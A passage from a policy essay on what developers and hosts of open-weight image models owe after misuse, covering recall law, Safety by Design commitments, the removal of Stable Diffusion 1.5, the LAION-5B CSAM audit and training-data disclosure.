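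Manufacturers dislike even this duty, partly because it never clearly ends. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes two law professors who helped draft the Restatement and called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". Models can also stay in use for a long time. In November 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, offenders on the dark web still preferred it to any other base model. But the third and fourth conditions limit the burden, because a seller need not give warnings that would reach nobody or cost too much.

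Section 11, on recalls, imposes a much lighter duty on sellers. Bexis (2024), who writes for lawyers on the manufacturers' side, quotes the text and collects rulings from dozens of states. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically requires the recall or the seller has volunteered to do one, and the seller then fails to act as a reasonable person would. The drafters feared that manufacturers would face incalculable costs if they had to recall older versions after every safety improvement. They also thought government agencies could gather better data on the consequences than courts could.

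In a 2010 case about a lift truck, the injured person argued before New York's highest court that the manufacturer should have recalled the truck for the same reasons that it should never have sold it. The court saw no justification for creating a separate duty on that basis. Likewise, a complaint that a company should not have published a model's weights concerns only the release. A separate duty after release requires something new, such as the discovery that people are sharing adapters made for abuse.

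Section 11 would require the company to recall the model only if a government ordered it to. If the company chose to withdraw the model anyway, it would have to take reasonable care, which would presumably mean deleting the files from all of its own pages, not just the best-known one. This creates an odd incentive not to withdraw the model at all, because the company can be liable for a careless withdrawal only if it starts one.

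A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. When a car maker recalls a car, it can often find the owner through registration records, and the owner has good reason to cooperate because the fault puts them in danger. Someone who keeps a model to make NCII has no wish to return it, and could hand over one copy while keeping another. Withdrawing a model is more like taking a product off the shelves. It spares the company the expense of tracking down old copies, which was one of the main reasons for limiting recalls, but lawful users can no longer download the model. Bexis reads the cases as also rejecting a general duty to stop selling a legal product. Product law therefore supports a duty to warn much better than a duty to withdraw.

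### What the industry has promised

The AI industry's own guidance asks for more than product law does. After a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, the nonprofit Partnership on AI published 15 measures for open models. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, place ten of them under preventing misuse, two under detecting it and three under responding to it. They give the model's developer a leading part in four of the last five:

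- watching public forums and social media for misuse;
- giving outsiders a secure way to report incidents;
- setting criteria for when to stop hosting a model or change its licence;
- publishing transparency reports.

The remaining measure, penalising users who break the rules, falls to hosting platforms and application developers.

Srikumar and colleagues also divide the work of preventing NCII. Developers screen the training data, people who adapt models add content filters, platforms act against models tailored for NCII, and applications detect abuse and let users report it. In our example, the person adapting the model is the abuser and won't add a filter, so the platform has to compensate for its absence. Their guidance isn't binding, and they warn that responsibilities can be neglected when so many people share them.

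Two nonprofits, Thorn (2024) and All Tech Is Human, persuaded eleven companies to commit publicly to a set of child-safety principles called Safety by Design. Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed up in April 2024, and Invoke followed in July. The principles cover how companies develop, deploy and maintain models. As part of maintenance, the companies promise to remove from their own platforms and search results models built to produce CSAM and services that "nudify" children. They also promise to find out how people might be abusing their models and to keep their safeguards effective as abusers adapt.

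These promises would not help the woman in our example, because they concern sexual harm to children and she is an adult. The duty to remove models also covers only each company's own services. Neither Black Forest Labs, which released Flux, nor Alibaba, which released Wan, is among the eleven. Nor is Hugging Face, although it helped write the accompanying paper. Stability AI committed to child safety in development, deployment and maintenance, while Meta (2024) accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate", which gives it considerable discretion.

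The companies also agreed to report on their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports, but only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed to them, and the others chose annual ones, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. The first report on all eleven companies came out in October 2025. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) states that the companies supplied the information themselves and that Thorn did not audit it. Companies could also decide whether to let Thorn list what they had not yet done. Stability AI, which has released some of the most widely misused image models, met its reporting commitment by pointing to its own transparency report.

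Civitai said it had removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce CSAM or other sexually exploitative material involving children, and had restored 15 of them with added safeguards. It was not yet testing new uploads for this ability before hosting them. Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios, had not tested its own models for it either. Mistral AI, a signatory, relied for image generation on Black Forest Labs, which had not signed. A year after making its promise, Mistral had not confirmed what Black Forest Labs did to prevent its models from producing CSAM.

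The summary published with Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) says that "open weight ≠ open season". Developers that publish weights should clean their training data, let users report problems and document their tests for misuse, just as they would for a closed model. They should also fund research into safeguards that survive tampering. Thorn has been trying to turn the principles into a formal standard through the engineering body IEEE, whose working group voted in September 2025 to put a draft to ballot. In its case study of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Thorn predicted that some organisations would refuse to commit, others would commit but not follow through, and others would move too slowly. It concluded that accountability would require legislation.

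## When should a developer withdraw the model itself?

Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024 is the clearest case of a company taking down an open-weight image model that offenders were using to make CSAM. Runway never gave this misuse as its reason, and within ten days someone else had uploaded a copy to the same hosting platform.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, published the model's weights on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, almost immediately asked Hugging Face to take them down. Its stated objection was about ownership, not safety. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on the model's page, julien-c, a Hugging Face employee, wrote that Stability AI regarded the release as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the model as disputed, left it up and asked both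 companies to reply in public. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then dropped its request.

Some people in that discussion guessed that Stability AI had wanted to make sexual deepfakes harder to produce before releasing the model, and several thanked Runway for not waiting. One of them said that version 1.5 continued the training of earlier versions, whose licence was irrevocable and let anyone redistribute the model or anything derived from it. If that is right, Stability AI would have struggled to recall version 1.5 on copyright grounds even in its first week.

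In June 2023, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). That December, the Observatory also found CSAM in the dataset that the model's training images came from. Runway kept the model online after both reports.

Before the removal, pressure came from two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, who were writing an essay about the model and the platforms that hosted it. Thorn advised them for several months and in August 2024 gave them a draft of its own case study, which set out who had built what. They asked the companies why the model was still available. It disappeared on 29 August. Their essay, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024), cites a data scientist's finding that people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more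 than six million times in the past month, more than any other image generator on the site.

Hugging Face told Harris and Willner that it had not removed the model. Thorn thought Runway had probably removed it but wrote that nobody had confirmed this. Runway had more or less confirmed it the day after the removal. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained.

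Runway's explanation has some support. It emptied its whole Hugging Face account, as a company giving up on open releases might, and now tells visitors there only that it no longer maintains a presence on Hugging Face and that they can find newer open models elsewhere on the site. But Harris had asked Runway about the model only days earlier, and six million downloads a month is a lot for a neglected research project. Both accounts could be true, since the questions may have sped up a removal Runway already planned. Nobody outside the company knows when it planned the removal, who approved it or whether it discussed CSAM. Harris and Willner claimed only that the removal was "seemingly in response to our questions".

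Copies of the model stayed up on GitHub and Civitai after the removal, and Civitai also had hundreds of derivatives. A Civitai spokesperson told Harris and Willner that the company did not know what data the model had been trained on. The spokesperson also said that Civitai would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse, although Thorn had published such evidence 14 months earlier.

By 7 September a user had also put the same model back on Hugging Face under another account. Hugging Face showed 2.98 million monthly downloads of this copy in January 2025, 3.77 million in April and 2.36 million in November. These figures are roughly 40% to 60% of the original's last known figure. Download counts overstate the number of users because some software downloads a model again every time it starts. Another copy was still online in July 2026.

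Lawful users noticed the removal. Nearly a year later, a user of Hugging Face's forum who wanted to train a version of the model found an error message where the licence agreement should have been, and asked the company to restore access. Another user pointed to the copy. People who relied on a related project saw a similar warning to use something else. Neither problem was hard to fix because the model was easy to find elsewhere, so the removal can't have been much of an obstacle to offenders who knew where to look.

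### Other models that disappeared

The program DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into nude images. The technology site Motherboard exposed it in June 2019, and its anonymous programmer took it offline the next day. Cole (2019), in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, reported that the programmer cited both overloaded servers and the potential for harm. People had already downloaded the program more than 500,000 times, according to *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI*.

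The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes the programmer's farewell message, which gave a high probability of misuse as the reason for the shutdown, even though the program had no use other than misuse. *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) reports a warning from the campaign group CCRI that people would keep using the copies they had. In mid-July, Poynter (2019) found the code still available on a popular code-hosting site.

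The case of GPT-4chan, a text model, was different because its host stepped in while its maker defended it. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, released it in June 2022 after fine-tuning an open model on posts from a notoriously abusive forum. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) explains that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download the model and produce similar language. Hugging Face first left the files up but, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, relied on warnings and disabled the widget that let visitors try the model in a browser.

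Critics wanted more, and Kilcher asked them to name a concrete harm that older, freely available models could not also have caused, as The Gradient recounts. This is a fair question about any withdrawal, but it is hard to answer within days of a release. The Algorithmic Bridge describes two other proposals. One was to make researchers register, describe their project and sign an agreement. The other, from João Gui, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, was to remove the weights completely before they did more harm, because they had been downloaded more than a thousand times. Hugging Face blocked all downloads and began working on access for researchers.

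A Hugging Face employee later wrote in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on the model's page, that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release and that the company should have asked for a delay. Acting then would have been much better. According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, the project was also on GitHub.

Microsoft withdrew its own model far sooner. On 25 August 2025 it released a speech generator that could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four voices. Eleven days later, it announced on the *VibeVoice* (2025) page that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. It did not describe the misuse. In an earlier version of the announcement, preserved in someone else's copy of the project, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had disabled the project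 "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

No developer could honestly be that confident about a model that people have already copied. Microsoft later reworded the announcement, and its page still linked to the weights of one version of the speech generator in 2026. In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller model with ready-made voices, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Anyone who wanted a different voice had to contact the company.

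We can learn less about misuse from other recent removals. Stability AI still offered a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on Hugging Face in late September 2025, but its pages for the 2.x models were gone by the end of the year. A student who needed one of the models for an exercise got an error, posted in *Repository Not Found for url*. On 31 October 2025 Google announced that it was removing its open model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, after a US senator complained that the model had invented allegations of sexual misconduct against her. Whitwam (2025) called the company "vague about the reasoning" in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

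OpenAI closed Sora, its hosted video generator, in March 2026. This was simpler than withdrawing an open model because nobody else had the weights. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes growing concern about non-consensual images made with the app. But in a statement, OpenAI's partner Disney attributed the closure to OpenAI leaving the video business for other priorities.

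### What a developer can do short of withdrawal

A developer that learns of serious misuse has several choices between leaving its page alone and deleting it for good:

- **Warn.** The developer adds what it has learned to the model card. Lawful users can still download the model, and people who adapt it learn which safeguards they need to add. Abusers can ignore the warning.
- **Deprecate.** In software this normally means telling users to stop relying on something, and what to use instead, while it still works. Runway used the word for a deletion.
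- **Close the easy route.** The developer turns off a demonstration or hosted version, as Google did with Gemma in AI Studio. This stops people who can't run the model themselves.
- **Give access on request.** The developer gates the model and asks applicants what they want it for, which means that somebody has to read the applications.
- **Remove the model until it is repaired.** The developer stops all downloads, says what is wrong and sets conditions for putting the model back.

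LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, took the dataset down in December 2023 after researchers found links to CSAM in it. Over the next eight months, LAION worked with Stanford and with anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain, deleted more than 2,000 links and published a cleaned version.

A model is harder to repair than a dataset. LAION could delete a link and leave the rest of its dataset intact, but nobody can reliably remove one image's influence from finished weights, so the developer may have to train the model again. That costs money, and a company that has moved on to newer products has little reason to spend it, so a "temporary" removal can easily become permanent. If the developer has no plans to retrain the model, it should tell lawful users so that they don't wait for a repaired version.

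Deciding how much notice to give is also difficult. Three months' warning would let a small business move to another model, but it would also give abusers three months to save a copy. That risk depends on the model's age. By 2024 anyone who wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 had had almost two years to download it, so a few weeks' notice would have done little additional harm. For a speech model less than two weeks old, a long notice period would have undone much of the benefit of acting early.

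### Deciding whether to withdraw

A developer has to compare the abuse that withdrawal would prevent with what lawful users would lose. Suppose that a is the share of new downloaders who would use the model for abuse, and s is the share of those whom withdrawal would actually stop, because they would find neither a copy nor a good substitute. H is the harm that each of them would have done. Among lawful downloaders, d is the share who would be left without an adequate replacement, and C is what each of them would lose. Withdrawal prevents more harm than it causes if

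a × s × H > (1 − a) × d × C

Suppose 100,000 more people would download a model, and 1% of them would abuse it. If withdrawing the model stops a tenth of the abusers, it stops 100 people. If a fifth of the 99,000 lawful users have no adequate replacement, it harms 19,800 people. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the average abuser it stops would have done more than 198 times as much harm as the average affected lawful user suffers. That is clearly so if the abuser would have made sexual images of a child and the lawful user loses an afternoon switching to another model. The case for withdrawal is much weaker if the abuser would have made a few crude pictures of a politician and the lawful user had built a business on the model.

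Nobody has measured these numbers for any real model, so a developer can't use the formula to settle a case, but it does show how much depends on s. If every would-be abuser can find a copy in minutes, s is close to zero, and even terrible harm gives the developer little reason to withdraw the model. Substitutes also reduce s. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image editors on Hugging Face, and seven of them undressed an AI-generated woman on request, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

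A developer should act early. When a model is new, few copies exist and few people depend on it, so s is high and d is low. Over time, s falls and d rises, even as the evidence of abuse improves. A developer that waits for certainty may withdraw the model too late to do much good.

Lawful users are easy to overlook because they rarely make the news. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who make and share image models for their own interest, including a hair designer whose model made Afro hair textures and a physiotherapist whose model made educational materials. Such people typically build on someone else's base model, so withdrawing it would make their own models harder for new users to run.

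### When the model itself is at fault

Sometimes a developer has reason to withdraw a model because of how it was made, even if withdrawing it won't stop anyone from misusing it. Harris and Willner argue that using a model trained on CSAM revictimises the children in those images, even if the user makes something harmless. Thorn adds that such a model has different weights from one trained on the same data without the CSAM, so everything it produces bears some trace of the abuse.

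That trace may be tiny, since one image among billions changes the weights very little. But a victim can object to the use of an image without showing that it had a measurable effect. A developer that keeps offering the model after learning of the images is choosing to distribute something made partly from a record of that child's abuse. This seems reason enough to stop, at least where the developer can offer lawful users another model.

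Thorn would go further and remove any model capable of producing CSAM until its developer has added safeguards. It describes this as a consensus among several leading technology companies and child-safety advocates. The rule is sensible if it covers only what a model can do as released. If it also covers what a model could do after fine-tuning, it would apply to nearly every capable open-weight image model, including carefully filtered ones. Withdrawing one company's model would then not prevent the abuse, because an abuser could fine-tune another.

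The same considerations give different answers for the four models whose developers or hosts acted over misuse or the threat of it, or were under pressure to do so:

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5, end of 2023 | DeepNude | GPT-4chan | Microsoft's speech generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | CSAM, including images of known victims | NCII | Hate speech and harassment | Not disclosed; impersonation and fraud were possible |
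| Abusive share of use | Unknown | Nearly all | Unknown | Unknown |
| Substitutes for abusers | Available, but offenders preferred this model | Copies of the same program | Many, according to Kilcher | Other voice models |
| Lawful dependence | Heavy | None worth protecting | A few researchers | Light after 11 days |
| Fault in the model | CSAM in its training data | Built for abuse | Trained largely on abusive posts | Few limits on whose voice it copied |
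| Best response | Remove until rebuilt | Withdraw for good | Access on request | Remove until repaired |

DeepNude is the easiest case, since nobody should have released it. With GPT-4chan, Kilcher's argument about substitutes had some merit, but researchers were almost the only people with a good reason to want the model, and they could have applied for access. Hugging Face blocked the model more strictly than that, partly because it had no suitable system ready for handling applications. Microsoft acted at about the right time, but it is hard to judge whether it did enough without knowing what the misuse was.

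There was already a good argument for restricting downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in June 2023, when Thorn and Stanford reported the abuse, though some would have objected that millions of people used the model lawfully and that offenders already had copies. By the end of that year, the case for withdrawal outweighed these objections, because researchers had found CSAM in the training data and most lawful users could switch to newer models. Runway was right to remove the model in August 2024, but it should have done so eight months earlier and kept it offline unless someone retrained it on clean data.

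### Giving the real reason

Runway's wording also mattered. A hosting platform that hears of a "planned deprecation" has no reason to remove its own copy, because companies retire old software all the time and users often preserve it. Civitai had said it would act on evidence of misuse, so a statement from Runway that it had withdrawn the model because offenders used it to make CSAM would have been hard for Civitai to dismiss. The people who uploaded new copies to Hugging Face might also have reconsidered, or Hugging Face might have stopped them.

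People who have built on a model need to know why it was withdrawn even more, and an error page doesn't tell them. If the developer has merely stopped maintaining it, they can carry on using it. If it contains a fault from its training data, their derivatives have inherited the fault and they should probably move to another base model. Kang and colleagues found that hobbyists were already unsure how responsibility was divided between themselves and the developers of the models they started from.

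Honest reasons for a withdrawal also help the public learn what kind of pressure works. Harris and Willner credited their questions with the removal, but only Runway can say whether they were right. If they were, asking a company a direct question can achieve in days what two damning reports did not in more than a year. If Runway's explanation was complete, their questions achieved nothing and advocates should try something else.

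A developer can say that it withdrew a model because of misuse, though its lawyers may prefer "deprecation" for fear that an admission could be used against it in court. Microsoft said in two sentences that it had found misuse and had removed its code for that reason, without describing the misuse or accepting blame. Giving the reason also need not advertise the model to more abusers. Offenders already knew about Stable Diffusion 1.5, so Runway would have told them nothing new by explaining why it had taken the model down.

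## What should a developer reveal about the training data?

In 2023, an outside researcher discovered that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained partly on CSAM. The researcher could find this only because the model's training images came from a public dataset. When the dataset is private, outsiders depend on the developer to tell them whether a misused model was trained on CSAM, and which other models were too.

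### How a model becomes able to produce CSAM

Thorn describes two ways a general image model can gain the ability to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It may learn directly from CSAM in its training data, or it may combine what it learns about sex from pictures of adults with what it learns about children from ordinary photographs. Specialists call the second way compositional generalisation, which also lets a model draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one.

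To stop a model from learning to produce CSAM directly from examples, developers need to find the CSAM in their training data, remove it and report it. A model can still produce CSAM by combining what it learned from adult sexual images and from pictures of children, all of which may be lawful. To prevent this, developers have to avoid training one model on both. Leaving out children would make the model useless for illustrating a school brochure, so it usually makes more sense to leave out the sexual images, which also makes it harder to create NCII of adults. Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux, reports in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it filters out several categories of nude and pornographic material and works with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) to remove known CSAM.

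Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed to what Stable Diffusion 1.5 can do. The audit report, as quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*, cautions that the CSAM did not necessarily add much to what the model could already generate by combining concepts. But it probably had some influence, and repeated copies of one image could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. A developer that says only that it removed CSAM may therefore have kept most of the training data that lets the model generate it.

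### The audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of about 5.85 billion images on the public web. The German nonprofit LAION compiled it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Each entry gave a link, a caption and a few computed values, such as the estimated likelihood that the image was explicit. LAION (2023) stressed that it distributed only links, so anyone training a model had to download the images. It had also tried to filter out illegal content before publishing the list.

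David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking the dataset in about September 2023, after someone reported suspicious content and could not get anyone to act. Thiel described the work in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The main checking service accepted five images a second by default. At that rate, checking every entry would have taken 37 years, so Thiel had to narrow down the search and combined several methods:

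- **Matching known images.** Thiel started with entries that LAION's own scores marked as probably explicit and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA compares a picture's fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse images. Its hashes are "perceptual", meaning that they stay similar if someone resizes the picture.
- **Similarity search.** The dataset came with a numerical representation of each image, in which pictures of similar things have similar numbers. Thiel used confirmed matches to find hundreds of thousands of further candidates, which then went through PhotoDNA.
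- **Classification.** PhotoDNA cannot recognise an image that nobody has catalogued. For these, Thiel used a machine learning classifier from Thorn that estimates whether a new image is CSAM.
- **Exact matching.** The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied cryptographic hashes, which change completely if anything in the file changes. They miss altered copies, but Thiel could compare them with hashes already in the dataset.

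Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are permitted to view abuse images, checked the likely matches and removed the false ones. The researchers did not look at the images.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in a training dataset. Outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries. The findings included many hundreds of known instances as well as new ones. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead but may have worked when developers downloaded the images for training. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the audit had found.

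### Eight months of repair

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and urged anyone with a copy to delete it or clean it. LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because earlier notice would have got the links offline sooner. But LAION already knew its filters might have missed something. 404 Media found that LAION's lead engineer had told a researcher there was "no guarantee" that LAION had removed every illegal link.

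Over the next few months, three partners gave LAION hashes of suspected images and links. LAION compared them with hashes it had computed in early 2023 for a different purpose, so it never had to open a suspicious link.

| Source of the hashes | Last list supplied, 2024 | Number of hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | March | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | March | 14 million | 1,129 |
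| Thiel | April | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links in total, fewer than the matches from each list added together, presumably because the lists overlapped. Checking against the IWF's list alone would have found fewer than 1% of them. A developer that says it checked its data "against known CSAM" could therefore have found nearly all of it or hardly any, depending on whose list it used and whether the hashes could match altered copies.

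LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and says the number refutes claims of many thousands. This goes too far, because the number is an upper bound only on what was on its partners' lists. Exact matching would have missed altered copies and images that no hotline had seen. LAION also concluded that the best current filters were not reliable enough without such lists.

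LAION also had to avoid revealing which links led to abuse material. Thiel had warned that if it deleted only those links, anyone could identify them by comparing the old and new versions of the dataset. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries that its filters had flagged as suspicious, along with the matches. Only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries was a match, so people with old copies could safely use the comparison to clean them.

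On 30 August 2024 LAION released two cleaned versions of its dataset, called "research" and "research-safe". The "research" version kept most of the adult sexual images, while "research-safe" removed about 176 million entries, including most of the explicit ones. Both are free of the known CSAM, but only "research-safe" does much to stop a model from combining sexual images with pictures of children. A developer that trains on either should say which version it used.

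LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly revealing private information about children, although LAION could confirm this for only some of them. It could not recall old copies of the dataset. Thorn found what appeared to be one on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn contacted it.

### Models that had already learned from the data

Cleaning a dataset has no effect on models already trained on it, because deleting the images doesn't change the models' weights. Kamachee and colleagues note that models trained on the original LAION data are still in common use.

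Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models, so taking down the dataset did little about it. The audit report recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures. When the cleaned dataset came out, Thiel praised LAION but told ABC News that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway had taken down Stable Diffusion 1.5 the day before. Thorn recommends that platforms remove any model trained on CSAM, as well as its derivatives, until someone has rebuilt it without those images. This is stricter than the audit report in one respect, because safeguards don't exempt a model from removal.

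The best argument against this is that rebuilding the model might not make it much safer. If the developer removed a few thousand abuse images but kept the adult sexual images and the pictures of children, the new model could still combine the two to generate abuse images. Thiel also acknowledges that some researchers need access to the old model to study how the abuse images affected it.

Image models can memorise individual training pictures, and lawyers disagree about whether the weights then count as a copy of those pictures. Thorn's case for withdrawal doesn't depend on the answer, because the abuse images affected the weights either way.

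A rule against models trained on CSAM will also mostly catch developers who are open about their training data, unless every developer has to disclose something. LAION published its dataset, so Thiel could check it, and Stable Diffusion came under pressure. A company that trained on the same images in private would face no such pressure. Thiel suspects that other image models have the same problem to varying degrees, and notes that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training.

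### What developers say now

Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports of ten popular families of open-weight video models for any mention of filtering sexual content out of the training data. Six reports didn't mention it, and the other four covered it in less than a paragraph. Only the report on NVIDIA's Cosmos had a paragraph or more on safeguards added after training. The search covered only reports in English, so it may have missed details in other languages.

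Of the ten developers, only the makers of CogVideoX answered the researchers' questions. They said they had done some filtering and testing, but did not say how much. Some companies wrote more about their users' duties than about their own. Three of the ten model families have licences with at least a paragraph on NCII, but none of the three has a technical report that mentions filtering the data.

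In its one sentence on the subject, Alibaba says it scored all of Wan 2.1's training data and filtered out "inappropriate content". Statements like this reveal little. If 2% of a billion training images were explicit, a filter that caught 95% of them would leave a million in the data, while one that caught 99.9% would leave 20,000. Alibaba's sentence would be true in both cases. It also omits what Alibaba counted as inappropriate and whether the company checked for known CSAM.

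Black Forest Labs has disclosed more about its training data in some places than in others. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no dataset, data documentation or research paper for the company's FLUX.2 model. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), published to comply with a California law, says only that the company takes steps to filter out harmful and illegal content. Yet four months earlier, the company had voluntarily explained what it filters, why, and with whose help.

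### What the EU's training-data summaries contain

Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of general-purpose AI models, including open-weight models, to publish a summary of the training data when they release a new model. For models already on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers the main public datasets, the websites that supplied the most data, and any use of customers' data or AI-generated data. The form also includes a general description of measures against illegal content, including CSAM. Developers do not have to give details that would reveal trade secrets.

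The form is a poor guide to whether a model can produce CSAM. The box on illegal content doesn't cover adult pornography or ordinary photographs of children, because both can be lawful. A developer could fill in every required field correctly without making clear that it trained one model on both. The list of websites might reveal this, but only if the developer collected the data itself.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in January 2026, one of which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five on how well the developer had filled in the Commission's form, not on whether its data was clean. Each summary could earn up to 242 points, depending on which parts of the form applied. The Swiss model Apertus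 scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. The one image model, Bria 3.2, did well, but its maker said that it used only licensed data, which the Commission asks very little about.

EU officials could enforce the rule from 2 August 2026, and many more summaries came out around then. In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin gave most of these summaries a C for transparency and a C- or D for usefulness. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a measure to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. No company named the specific websites it collected data from. xAI's summary for Grok mentioned no measures to remove CSAM.

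Later in the year, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. Those 46 included four versions of FLUX.2. Alibaba, the developer of Wan, was on neither list.

Black Forest Labs published a summary of the training data for its next model, FLUX 3. In the part on illegal content, Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says the company "follows applicable laws and best practices", lists preprocessing, deduplication and filtering, and links to a policy. It doesn't mention the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). AI Accountability Lab's *FLUX.3* (2026) gave this part of the form, which also covers copyright, 17 out of 100 for completeness.

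Developers may give better answers about their training data under pressure from regulators. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

After serious misuse, a developer should publish enough for other people to decide whether to keep using, hosting or building on the model:

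| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Sources | Each public dataset and its exact version; the main websites; whether the data included both adult sexual images and pictures of children |
| Filters | What each filter looked for, how much it removed and how much it missed when tested |
| Audits | Who checked the data and when, whose lists they used, and whether their hashes could recognise altered copies |
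| Known contamination | How many images outside experts confirmed, how many remain suspected, and whether the developer reported them |
| Affected versions | Every model the developer trained on the data, and the first release without the problem |

Developers rarely publish how much their filters miss, although for adult material it isn't hard to estimate. Reviewers can check a random sample of the images that the filter let through. If they find nothing explicit in 10,000 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 300,000 explicit images in a dataset of a billion. The developer should therefore publish the sample size as well as the result. Its staff aren't allowed to look for CSAM, so it would have to ask a child-protection organisation to help test the filter for that.

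A developer may not have good records of an old model's training data. The Commission lets developers of models released before August 2025 leave gaps in their training data summaries if they explain why. Developers should be just as open about gaps after misuse, because "we did not check for CSAM" is more useful to a hosting platform than a general statement about best practices.

### Reasons to hold something back

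The law makes companies nervous about looking for CSAM in their own data. Thiel explained that people who suspected a problem in LAION-5B were not allowed to search for such images and had to report any they found, so for a long time nobody investigated properly. Hash matching removes much of this difficulty because it lets a company find and delete known images without anyone viewing them. But a company that announces what it found also admits that it once stored illegal images, and Thiel thought nobody was quite sure how the law treated a thousand such images among billions. A developer that finds CSAM should report it to a hotline and take legal advice before publishing a number, but it can describe its sources and filters without waiting.

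Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding this information. A competitor learns very little from the share of explicit images that a filter missed, or from the fact that a model was trained on both pornography and pictures of children. A list of data suppliers may be useful to competitors, though, and a list of websites may attract copyright claims. If the sources must stay secret, the developer can let an independent auditor examine the data in confidence and publish the findings.

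A more serious danger is that disclosure could lead people to abusive material. Developers should publish the number of suspected images but never their links, captions or hashes, which should go only to organisations that can lawfully handle them. Naming a little-known contaminated model could also advertise it to offenders, so before naming it, the developer should stop offering downloads and privately give the main hosting platforms a few days to do the same. A much longer delay would leave people building on the model without knowing what it was trained on.

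## Which fine-tuned models should be refused, and how can they be recognised?

Training-data disclosures cover only what a releaser put into its base model, not what other people add later. An adapter trained on a small set of photographs can teach the model the face of someone unknown to the releaser. A hosting platform has to decide whether to carry such an adapter, and the releaser has to decide whether to object. Both need a way to distinguish derivatives made for abuse from the far larger number that could be abused.

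### Purpose and capability

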